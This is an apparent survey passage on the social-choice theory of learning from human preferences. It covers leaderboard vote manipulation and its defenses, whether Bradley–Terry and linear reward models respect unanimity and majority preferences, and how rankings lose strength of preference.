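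The main tests of false votes assumed that the voter knew which models had written the responses. Separate tests found that voters could often identify the models, so anonymity is only partial protection. The number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so the same attack would take about 50 times as many false votes there as it did in the test data.

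Proposed defenses include detecting automated accounts, requiring voters to log in, limiting similar submissions, and balancing votes across types of prompt. Another defense changes the fit so that wins by highly ranked models count more, in imitation of reciprocal-rank points. The best version reduced the largest rise caused by adding copies from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. Full reciprocal weights increased the average rise to 4.39 places.

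Fleisig and colleagues also propose a smoothed Bradley–Terry model, which they have not yet tested. The ordinary model gives each language model m a weight w_m. The smoothed one gives each response x, together with its prompt, the score

S(x) = sum over all responses z in the data of w_m(z) × K(x, z),

where m(z) is the model that wrote z and K measures how similar x and z are. The chance that x beats y is then S(x) / (S(x) + S(y)). Since similar responses share much of their score, a cluster of votes on one kind of prompt should separate the models less than the same number of votes spread over many kinds.

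How well this works depends on the similarity measure K. If all responses are equally similar under K, the model gives both responses in every comparison an even chance of winning, and the votes have no effect. If each response is similar only to itself, the method reduces to the ordinary model. When nothing else in the data is similar to a comparison, repeating it multiplies both scores by the same number, so the copies keep their full influence. The protection therefore has to come from other votes on similar prompts, and it will also weaken honest votes that happen to cluster.

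### Do paid annotators rank strategically?

There is almost no direct evidence that paid annotators misreport their preferences to steer a model. The work on strategic annotators consists mainly of theorems, and the leaderboard results are simulations of what a manipulator could do. Annotators also have less reason to manipulate rankings than a company competing on a leaderboard. They usually don't see the other rankings, may never use the resulting model, and can lose work if their answers look wrong. The risk of losing work could lead them to misreport in a different way, by giving the answers they think the developer wants.

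Evidence of unreliable answers is much stronger, but it doesn't establish a motive. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistency had not averaged out. People without firm opinions can produce the same pattern. A strategic annotator might even look unusually consistent, because burying the same kind of response every time produces orderly rankings.

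Tools for detecting careless annotators may therefore miss strategic ones. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive each user of a chatbot is from how often they prefer the stronger of two models. Their formula for the chance that a user chooses the first model's response is

1/2 + η × (p − 1/2),

where p is the share of all people who would prefer that response and η runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Someone who deliberately reverses certain answers would need a negative η on those comparisons, which the formula excludes. If the reversals were rare, the person's overall η could remain high, and the filter would keep their data.

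Pay may also give annotators a reason to misreport. Yan and Zhang (2024), in *The Human-AI Substitution game*, analyze an annotator who is paid per label and will be replaced by the trained model. The annotator can earn more by declining to label the most informative examples, which slows the model's learning. A rule that makes honest ranking the best way to influence the model would not remove this incentive, because the annotator does not care which response wins.

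## Unanimity and majority when one function scores every response

In the earlier proofs about Bradley–Terry, each response had its own score, which could be set independently of the others. A real reward model computes every score from one set of parameters, so it can violate even unanimity by reversing a preference that every annotator shares.

### What free scores guarantee

In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia studied maximum-likelihood fits of models in which the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their scores. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both of this kind.

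These fits satisfy a version of unanimity. Suppose D beat E more often than it lost to E, and that against every other response D won more often and lost less often than E did. Then D's score is at least as high as E's, because otherwise exchanging the two scores would raise the likelihood. When every annotator prefers D to E and compares all the pairs many times, the data will almost certainly meet this condition.

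The fits are also monotonic, meaning that an extra win for D over E raises D's score, and lowers E's, relative to every other response. Extra wins can still change the order of the other responses. In a four-item example from the paper, extra wins for one item over another made the remaining two swap places.

Bradley–Terry violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the output to match the majority preferences whenever they form a ranking. For the jokes, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but Bradley–Terry returns B, A, C. Noothigattu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the fit reflects a strong preference (here B's 5–0 win over C) but overrides a weaker majority elsewhere.

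Separability also fails. It requires that if D scores above E in each of two datasets, D also scores above E in the merged dataset. Suppose two teams of annotators compare D and E only with a third response, F.

| Data | D beats F | E beats F | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 9 of 10 | 80 of 100 | D |
| Team 2 | 30 of 100 | 2 of 10 | D |
| Both teams | 39 of 110 | 82 of 110 | E |

Most of D's comparisons come from the team that liked F, and most of E's from the team that didn't. If every pair were compared equally often, Bradley–Terry would rank the responses in the same order as Borda. It would then satisfy separability, because Borda points add up across teams.

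### One set of parameters for every response

Halpern and colleagues describe one way to build a reward model: keep a pretrained language model's embedding of each response fixed, and train only a final linear layer on top. If the embedding of a response is the list of features (x₁, …, x_d), its reward is

r = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d,

and training can adjust only the weights θ.

Suppose the only feature of the responses is sharpness, which is 2 for the biting joke A, 1 for the mild joke B and 0 for the refusal C. A positive θ gives the order A, B, C and a negative θ gives C, B, A, so no θ can put B, the middle response, first. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the same five rankings now gives θ = 0.58 and the order A, B, C, so A wins, whereas B won with free scores.

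More features allow more rankings. If there are at most d + 1 responses and their features are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), every ranking is possible. With two features, four responses in general position can have 12 of the 24 rankings. The share shrinks quickly as the number of responses grows relative to the number of features.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) built a theory on this restriction in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. In their linear social choice model, each annotator has a private weight vector and ranks the responses by it. The developer sees the rankings and must return a feasible ranking, meaning one that some weight vector can produce. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) states the assumption behind such models, that embeddings are rich enough for people's preferences to be linear functions of them.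 This assumption is motivated by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in their embedding space.

Training then minimizes a total loss,

sum over annotators and pairs of ℓ(r_loser − r_winner),

where ℓ(x) = ln(1 + exp(x)) for Bradley–Terry. Ge and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind fails both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency if ℓ can fall below its value at zero and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. This covers nearly every loss in common use. The failure needs no missing data or uneven sampling, since it occurs with complete rankings from every annotator. It also occurs when the majority ranking is feasible, so the right answer was available to the fit.

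### How long comparisons outweigh a short one

The reason for the failure is easiest to see with a single annotator. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives such an example, with three responses, two features and a weight vector that must have length 1. In a numerical version, the annotator's own reward is 0.5x₁ + x₂.

| Response | Features | Annotator's reward | Fitted reward |
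|---|---|---|---|
| J | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| K | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| L | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The only annotator prefers L to K, so the preference is unanimous. But the fitted function scores K above L. Its weights are about (0.998, 0.056), almost entirely on the first feature.

| Comparison | Loss with the annotator's own direction | Loss with the fitted direction |
|---|---|---|
| J over K | 0.49 | 0.31 |
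| J over L | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| L over K | 0.67 | 0.74 |

J is far from both K and L, in nearly the same direction, so putting weight on the first feature greatly reduces the loss on both comparisons involving J. K and L are so close together that the loss on their comparison stays between 0.62 and 0.77 whatever the weights are. Because the weight vector has a fixed length, the fit favors the two comparisons involving J, even though this slightly raises the loss on the comparison between K and L.

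Without the length limit, the problem would disappear here, because multiplying the annotator's own weights by a large number drives all three losses toward zero, and only weights that give the correct order can do that. But disagreement among annotators also limits the weights. When some annotators prefer J to K and others prefer K to J, any large gap between the two scores produces a large loss, so the weights cannot grow indefinitely.

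Ge and colleagues use disagreement in this way in a construction with six responses, though Hollender and Kraiczy point out that four are enough. In the following four-response version, three annotators have the reward x₁ + 2x₂ and two have the reward −x₁.

| Response | Features | Reward for the three | Reward for the two | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.32 |
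| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0004 |

All five annotators prefer S to R, but the fit puts R above S. The fit also contradicts the majority ranking P, Q, S, R, which the three annotators' own weights would produce.

At a β of 10, the reversal changes the odds between R and S by less than half a percent. It also disappears if S is easier to tell apart from R. When S is at (−0.1, 0.1), ten times as far away, the fit gives S a reward of about 0.06, and the fitted rewards match the unanimous preference. The theorem shows that unanimity is not guaranteed, but its standard examples involve near-duplicates, for which a reversal does little harm.

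### Why a larger function is not enough

Hollender and Kraiczy show that polynomials of any fixed degree, though more flexible than linear functions, can still fail both unanimity and majority consistency, even with only two features and three annotators. They assume a loss that is strictly convex, bounded below, differentiable, and increasing at zero, as the Bradley–Terry loss is.

The construction starts from annotators who disagree about every pair of responses except one. Two of them care only about the first feature, and one cares only about the second. The responses are placed so that −x₁ − x₂ is the only polynomial of the allowed degree that gives all but one of them exactly the scores a free fit would choose. The remaining response is at (δ, δ), very close to a response at (0, 0). Every annotator prefers it to the one at (0, 0) because it has slightly more of both features, but the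 polynomial gives it a lower score.

For polynomials of degree k, this takes k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear function, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10. A polynomial of high enough degree could therefore handle any one of these examples, but for any fixed degree, new examples appear as the number of responses grows.

A second theorem extends the failure of unanimity to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For every fixed width of at least two, the network can fail unanimity under some finite limit on the size of its parameters. The number of responses in this result grows with the cube of the width.

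### Regressing on Borda points

A linear reward model can also violate unanimity when a developer trains it by least squares to predict each response's Borda points. This can happen even though the points, a form of positional scoring, respect unanimity themselves.

Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues already covers least-squares regression on Borda points when every pair has the same number of comparisons. The theorem applies to the squared loss (1 + r_loser − r_winner)², which is strictly convex and falls below its value at a reward difference of zero. With equal comparison counts, expanding the squares and collecting the terms for each response shows that minimizing this loss is the same as the Borda regression, up to a constant and a change of scale.

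A small example needs only one annotator, whose reward is 2x₁ + x₂.

| Response | Features | Annotator's reward | Borda points | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (8, −4) | 12 | 3 | 3.1 |
| X | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Y | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Z | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The regression reverses the annotator's order and puts Y a fifth of a point above X, although the two are not near-duplicates. This happens because Borda's rule uses equal steps. W is far ahead of the rest in the annotator's own reward, but Borda's rule puts it only one point above X. To keep W's prediction near 3, the regression has to shrink the weight on the first feature relative to the second, which lowers X's prediction relative to Y's.

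Bradley–Terry would recover the correct ranking for this profile, because with one consistent annotator and a feasible ranking, it can drive every loss toward zero. Changing the points doesn't help in general, since for any strictly decreasing points for four places, some features produce the same kind of reversal. The problem comes from making one restricted function fit many targets at once, whether those targets are points or probabilities.

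### Evenly spread comparisons

Changing the data can restore unanimity where a larger function cannot. For linear rewards, only the difference between the two feature vectors matters in a comparison. Its direction determines who prefers which response, and its length determines how much the comparison can affect the loss. In the example with J, K and L, long differences in one direction outweighed a short one in another.

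Hollender and Kraiczy consider the ideal case in which the differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Unanimity then holds for any loss that is convex, never decreasing, bounded below, differentiable, and increasing at zero, if at least two annotators have different directions. It also holds for comparisons that are not in the data.

The proof relies on symmetry. For weights of a given length, each annotator's part of the loss depends only on the angle between the weights and that annotator's direction, and it falls as the angle narrows. If the weights contradicted a unanimous preference, turning them toward the direction everyone prefers would narrow the angle for every annotator and lower the loss, so the weights could not have been optimal.

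For Bradley–Terry, the same symmetry implies that the fitted weights point exactly in the direction of the average of the annotators' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. If every annotator's reward rises along some direction, the average reward does too, which means the average always respects unanimity. The average is also consistent with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite. Under that theorem, if a group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

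An average does not always follow the majority, however. Suppose three annotators care only about the first feature and two only about the second. The fitted weights are proportional to (3, 2). If a response gains one unit of the first feature and loses two of the second, the three annotators prefer the change, but the reward changes by 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1, up to scale. Majority consistency would require the weights (1, 0), which ignore the other two annotators. If one of the three changed sides, the required weights would switch to (0, 1). Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here, and for real differences in taste a compromise does seem more sensible than such a jump.

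A developer can easily make the differences equal in length by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. If lengths vary with direction, unanimity can fail even when the directions are evenly spread. Covering the directions evenly is much harder. A developer can give more weight to comparisons in rare directions, but may have to collect new ones, and the theorem doesn't give the number a finite dataset would need. An embedding may have hundreds of dimensions, and real responses probably don't differ along all of them. Doubling the scale of one feature also makes an even spread uneven, so the developer has to decide which scale is right.

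### Building the axioms into the rule

Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a procedure that enforces unanimity directly. They call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (another name for unanimity). It starts from each response's Copeland score, the number of majority contests it wins.

1. List every unanimous preference as a constraint.
2. Go through the responses from the highest Copeland score down. Give first place to the first one that some weight vector can rank first while meeting all the constraints.
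3. Keep that response in first place and fill second place in the same way.
4. Continue until every place is full.

Each check is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The program searches for weights that make a's reward exceed b's by at least 1 for every pair whose order is fixed. For m responses, the number of programs grows with m². In the example with P, Q, R and S, the Copeland scores are 3, 2, 0 and 1. The weights (1, 2) produce the matching order P, Q, S, R, so the procedure returns that order.

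The resulting rule satisfies unanimity and returns the majority ranking whenever that ranking is feasible. A response that most annotators rank first comes first, and a winner stays in first place if an annotator moves it up. The rule does not satisfy separability. It needs the explicit list of unanimous preferences because Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority. Kemeny's rule also violates unanimity when the output must be a feasible ranking.

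The procedure works only if some weight vector satisfies all the unanimous preferences together. If each annotator's ranking is feasible, as the model assumes, the weights that produce any one of those rankings satisfy them all. But suppose all five annotators ranked the jokes B, C, A and sharpness were still the only feature. Preferring B to C requires a positive weight and preferring C to A requires a negative one, so the procedure returns nothing.

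The procedure also determines only the order of the responses, and many weight vectors can produce the same order with different reward gaps. A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests that the practical benefit can be small. On a version of the six-response example with 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair, the procedure respected unanimity in all thirty runs at every sample size. But with enough comparisons, Bradley–Terry's top-ranked response was just as good for the worse-off group as the procedure's.

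#### Allowing exceptions to the linear function

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop the assumption that annotators' rankings are feasible. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each response's linear reward. A linear program finds the weights and slack values that satisfy the axioms with the smallest total slack. Every required preference must hold by a fixed margin, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1.

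If the majority preferences form a cycle, no reward can satisfy all of them. The method orders the responses by how many majority contests they lose, from fewest to most, and drops the majority preferences that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because a response that everyone prefers to another always loses fewer contests than the other. The corrected rewards satisfy unanimity and majority consistency and put a Condorcet winner first, whatever the features are.

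However, the corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a new response has only its linear reward, and the weights that need the least slack may order the data badly. In one of the paper's examples, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The program chooses a negative weight, which without the corrections reverses four of the annotator's six pairwise preferences, while a positive weight would reverse only two.

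A second program therefore adds a penalty for each pair that the linear part fails to order by the required margin. On the four-response example, it finds the positive weight, while total slack rises from about 3.0 to 5.0. This penalty is a hinge loss on the majority's preferences. The program uses only the direction of each majority, so the impossibility result for rules of that kind applies to the linear part. The axioms are guaranteed to hold for the corrected rewards, but not for the weights that a developer would use on new responses.

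Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear part on rankings from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project on group deliberation. Groups of five people had each ranked four statements written by a language model. The main test used 500 questions (2,000 statements) and a fixed embedding with 768 features. Other tests used compressed embeddings, some with only 100 questions. The table gives the share of preferences that the linear rewards reversed in tests with 500 questions.

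| Features | All majority preferences: second program | All majority preferences: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous only: second program | Unanimous only: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 24.4% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

With the full embedding, the second program reversed 16.12 percentage points fewer preferences than linear Bradley–Terry. In the 500-question tests with a compressed embedding, though, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer of the unanimous preferences. A method that counts each majority preference once may reverse a 5–0 preference to preserve two 3–2 ones, while Bradley–Terry gives the 5–0 preference more weight. With 100 questions, however, the second program reversed slightly fewer unanimous preferences than Bradley–Terry at 25, 50 and 75 features, and slightly more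 at 100.

The large gap in the last row does not show which method would do better on new statements, because the violations come from the same rankings that the methods were fitted to. Four statements per question leave 1,500 independent score gaps, and 768 adjustable weights can fit a large part of them even if they capture nothing general. The Bradley–Terry fit also had the same limit on the size of its weights and stopped after at most 100 steps. The size limit barely affects a program that needs a margin of only 0.00001, but it makes Bradley–Terry give up accuracy on short comparisons.

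### Networks that learn their own features

Training a large reward model usually adjusts the embedding along with the last layer, as Halpern and colleagues note, so the theorem about linear rewards does not apply directly. If a network is flexible enough to give every response in its training data whatever score fits best, the results for free scores, including unanimity, apply to those responses. They do not cover new responses, whose scores depend on how the network generalizes.

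Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their impossibility results extend to networks of any fixed depth and width, and to transformers of a fixed architecture, with suitable limits on the parameters. Even if the conjecture is true, the theorems would only prove that bad cases exist. The known cases depend on carefully arranged features, and we can't tell from them how often a reward model trained on ordinary data reverses a unanimous preference. The 2.2 percent for Bradley–Terry in the deliberation data is the nearest available figure, and it comes from a linear function on a frozen embedding.

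Ordinary preference data would rarely reveal such a reversal, because most pairs have a label from only one annotator and complete agreement is uncommon in a large, varied group. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "annotators" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a model judges each pair of responses by each principle. A response that is worse on all three should not get the higher reward. A developer with such judgments can test for this by setting aside pairs on which every principle agrees and counting how many the trained reward model ranks incorrectly.

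## What rankings leave out: strength of preference

A ranking gives the order of an annotator's preferences but not their strength. The table below shows two invented sets of utilities that produce the same five rankings of the jokes. Utility means the benefit an annotator gets from a response, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Invented utilities | Three annotators (A, B, C) | Two annotators (A, B, C) | Average (A, B, C) |
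|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.60, 0.94, 0.36 |
| Set 2 | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.60, 0.32, 0.08 |

The mild joke, B, has the highest average utility in Set 1, and the biting joke, A, has the highest in Set 2. A method that uses only rankings has to choose the same joke both times. Borda's rule and Bradley–Terry choose B, even though its average benefit in Set 2 is little more than half that of A.

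### A minority with more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, using its customers' judgments of which responses are more helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers have high incomes and prefer other content. The utilities in this table are again invented.

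| Students | Share | Utility if the response mentions the grant | Utility if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Low-income | 20% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, but leaving it out wins 80 percent of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives leaving it out a reward that is ln 4, or 1.39, higher. At a β of 1, training multiplies the odds of leaving the grant out by 4, and at a β of 10 it multiplies them by about a million. The fitted gap depends on the share of comparisons each option wins, not on how much anyone gains or loses.

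Bradley–Terry can rank one response first even when another has a higher average utility and wins every majority contest, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. This happens in Set 2 of the joke utilities, where Bradley–Terry puts B first.

### Borda's rule as an average percentile

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how Borda's rule treats utility. For each annotator, replace a response's utility with its percentile, meaning the share of responses that the annotator likes less, with the response itself counted as half. The response's Borda score is the average of these percentiles:

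Borda score of a = average over annotators of F(u(a)),

where u is an annotator's utility and F converts it to that annotator's percentile. Average utility is the same formula without F.

In the Pell Grant example, each student's preferred response is at the 75th percentile and the other is at the 25th. The low-income students' gain of 0.9 and the high-income students' gain of 0.1 therefore both become 50 percentage points.

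When many responses have normally distributed utilities, moving from the average to one standard deviation above it raises a response's percentile from 50 to 84, but moving from two to three standard deviations above raises it only from 97.7 to 99.9. Borda's rule therefore gives extreme utilities less weight than an average would. This works against the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Maskin argues that a middle place reveals intensity, and this recovers some of the lost information, but only on average and only for responses that nothing else distinguishes.

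Borda order and average utility agree in one important case. Each annotator's utility for a response can be written as the population average for that response plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, then under a mild further condition, the response with the higher average utility of any two wins more often against any given rival, so it also has the higher Borda score. Random errors of judgment may fit this description fairly well. The Pell Grant example does not, because the students who gain most from a mention of the grant are the ones who lose most when it is missing.

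### Why more comparisons don't help

If annotators could report their utilities as numbers, least-squares regression would learn the average utility of each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can recover even the order of these averages for every population from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

Halpern and colleagues explain why this can happen with only two responses. If the chance of preferring X to Y rose linearly with the difference in reward, X's share of the vote would reveal the average difference. But in these three populations, each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. The model's logistic curve flattens toward its ends, so a very strong preference adds little more to the vote than a fairly strong one.

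| Population | Reward of X minus reward of Y | Vote for X | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everyone | 50% | 0 |
| Minority strongly for X | 4 for 20%, −0.49 for 80% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Minority strongly for Y | −4 for 20%, 0.49 for 80% | 50% | −0.41 |

If each annotator answers once and anonymously, the three populations produce identical data.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) argues that average reward is still the natural target for a single model that serves everyone. Even if we knew a group's choices perfectly, we could infer its rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves its choices unchanged, but it can change which group is worst off, and it changes the product of the groups' rewards. Weighted averages avoid this problem, and under weak technical conditions they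 are the only targets that do. Giving each person equal weight is then the obvious choice.

This argument assumes that a unit of reward means the same for different people, but we cannot establish this from their choices. An annotator who answers very consistently may care a lot or may just be paying attention. People may also care about how reward is distributed, not just its average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but an egalitarian would choose the first.

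#### Responses that nobody loves

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which Borda's rule favors a mediocre response. Three equally common types of user have these rewards for summaries of different lengths.

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

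Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they have the highest Borda score because they beat both short and long ones, though only 50.3 percent of the time. At a β of 10, training on the fitted rewards would raise the odds of a medium summary against a short one by about 14 percent. Training on the average rewards would instead multiply the odds of a short summary against a medium one by 28. The main harm under a strong divergence penalty is therefore a missed improvement, but without any penalty, the model would write only medium summaries.

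Shirali and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers as responses and estimated each political group's rewards from its answers. Borda's rule ranked the third answer first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' top choice, had the highest average reward. The estimates depend on a model that links how often people give an answer to how strongly they prefer it. The researchers also selected the question, though they report similar mismatches in other Pew surveys.

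### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using Anthropic's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They trained reward models on each kind of label separately and on both together. They then counted how often each model scored the unsafe response above the safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers.

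Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single number. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and sets the chance that response a beats response b to

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A second, categorical version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced utilities. Once the model is trained, a developer can score responses by the low end of the distribution, here the 1st percentile, which penalizes responses that are good by one standard and bad by another.

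| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the categorical model's distribution nearly halved the rate of unsafe choices, from the standard model's 25.1 percent to 13.4 percent, but helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. That loss came entirely from switching to the categorical model, not from using its low end. Without the low end, both distributional models chose the unsafe response more often than the standard model did.

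The distributions also helped detect the mixture. In the version with normal distributions, differences between responses explained 89 percent of the variation in utility when the labels were only about helpfulness, 77 percent when they were only about harmlessness, and 53 percent when the two kinds were combined. A developer who sees a low figure can look for a missing variable.

These results come from reward models of the time, not from chatbots trained with them. The method is also still limited by comparison data, because it infers the spread of utilities from the same votes. To do this, it assumes a shape for the distribution and treats the utilities of two responses as independent.

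### How much average benefit can a rule lose?

A method that cannot always find the best response may still find a fairly good one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a method can fall short by its distortion, the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method always gets at least half of the best possible average. In the Pell Grant example, leaving the grant out gives a ratio of 0.6 to 0.5, or 1.2, for that one population.

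They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each annotator prefers x to y with probability σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function. The number η measures how sharply annotators' choices respond to differences in utility and is the same for everyone. They also assume that each comparison uses two responses drawn independently from a fixed pool, that data are unlimited, and that there is no penalty for moving the model away from its starting point.

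If each annotator makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many responses. For large η this is about η/2. The Borda winner, which is also the Bradley–Terry winner, has a distortion of at most D², or about η²/4. Its distortion is also at least about η when η is large, twice the best possible. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly D.

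| η | Chance of preferring a response worth 1 to one worth 0 | Best possible distortion | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues consider a distortion of 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case. It guarantees 43 percent of the best average utility, while the upper bound for Borda guarantees only 18 percent.

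#### Where the loss comes from

The lower bound uses a population like the one in which a minority strongly prefers X. Suppose η is 4.60 and 19 percent of annotators give response X a utility of 1 and all other responses 0, while the remaining 81 percent give X a utility of 0 and the others 0.1. Every contest then ends in a tie, even though X's average utility is about 0.19, 2.3 times that of each other response (about 0.08). Since the votes don't distinguish X from the rest, no rule can do better than guessing, and with many responses a guess will nearly always miss X.

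D is the ratio of two slopes of the logistic curve, its slope at zero and its average slope from zero to η. The first determines how much a slight preference affects the vote per unit of utility, and the second does the same for the strongest possible preference. The upper bound for Borda includes the factor D twice because Borda never compares its winner directly with the best response. The proof instead compares each of them with the pool, and each comparison can lose a factor of D.

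Sharper choices weaken the guarantees because annotators who always choose the response they prefer reveal only the order of their preferences. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, Borda's rule picks a response with an average reward of 4.5 over one with an average of 5 under ordinary Bradley–Terry choices, but picks the better one when choices are half as sharp. When choices are very noisy, however, it takes many more comparisons to tell the responses apart.

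In the limit of perfectly consistent annotators, Borda's distortion is infinite. In the joke example, suppose three annotators value A at 1 and the other responses at almost 0, while the remaining two annotators value all three responses at almost 0. A's average utility is then about 0.6, and B's is close to 0.

#### When training must stay near the starting model

The guarantee for Bradley–Terry rewards becomes much weaker when training can move the model only a limited distance from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can then grow exponentially with η. In a numerical example with η = 10, one annotator in 5,000 values response X at 1 and responses Y and Z at 0. Everyone else values Z at 1, Y at 0.1 and X at 0. If Z makes up more than about 99.99 percent of the comparison pool, the fit depends almost entirely on comparisons with Z, and X wins slightly more of those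 than Y does. X therefore gets a higher reward than Y, although Y's average utility is 500 times as high.

This matters only when the model cannot learn to write Z, which is better than both. If the starting model hardly ever writes Z and the limit on training keeps it that way, the model is left with X and Y, and training pushes it toward X. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited even at a fixed η. Maximal lotteries, computed under the same limit on training, still have a distortion of D in all these cases.

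The example requires an extreme mismatch between the comparison pool and the starting model, but developers often take both from the same model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the two match. Oko and colleagues have since published a follow-up subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, which Halpern and colleagues cite.

#### Loss without disagreement

Average benefit can be lost even if one person supplies all the rankings. Zhao and colleagues study a model that cannot match its strategy perfectly to every prompt, treating prompts as voters and strategies as candidates. They prove that even with unlimited, error-free rankings, any training method can fall short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

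Backtracking, in which a model rechecks and revises its own reasoning, may be a practical example. It can correct an answer to a hard problem but makes the response to an easy one longer. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Pro compare pairs of correct answers to 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, and in most pairs it preferred the answer without backtracking. Training on such preferences would discourage backtracking, even though its occasional benefits may outweigh its frequent small drawbacks. Collecting numerical ratings can help avoid this problem. To keep the loss within a constant factor, it is enough for the number of ratings to grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

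### Asking annotators for more

Asking each annotator the same question twice can distinguish indifference from disagreement between annotators. Suppose the annotators in the three tied populations compare X and Y twice, with independent errors. Indifferent annotators repeat their first answer 50 percent of the time, while annotators in each of the other two populations repeat it 62 percent of the time. The repeat rate is therefore evidence that preferences differ, but not of whether the minority with strong feelings favors X or Y.

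Comparisons of different pairs can reveal more. Halpern and colleagues describe two recent results for models in which each person's reward is linear in known features. The first is that one comparison per annotator is not enough to optimize an egalitarian goal. The second is that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of preferences, so a developer could optimize any measure of welfare.

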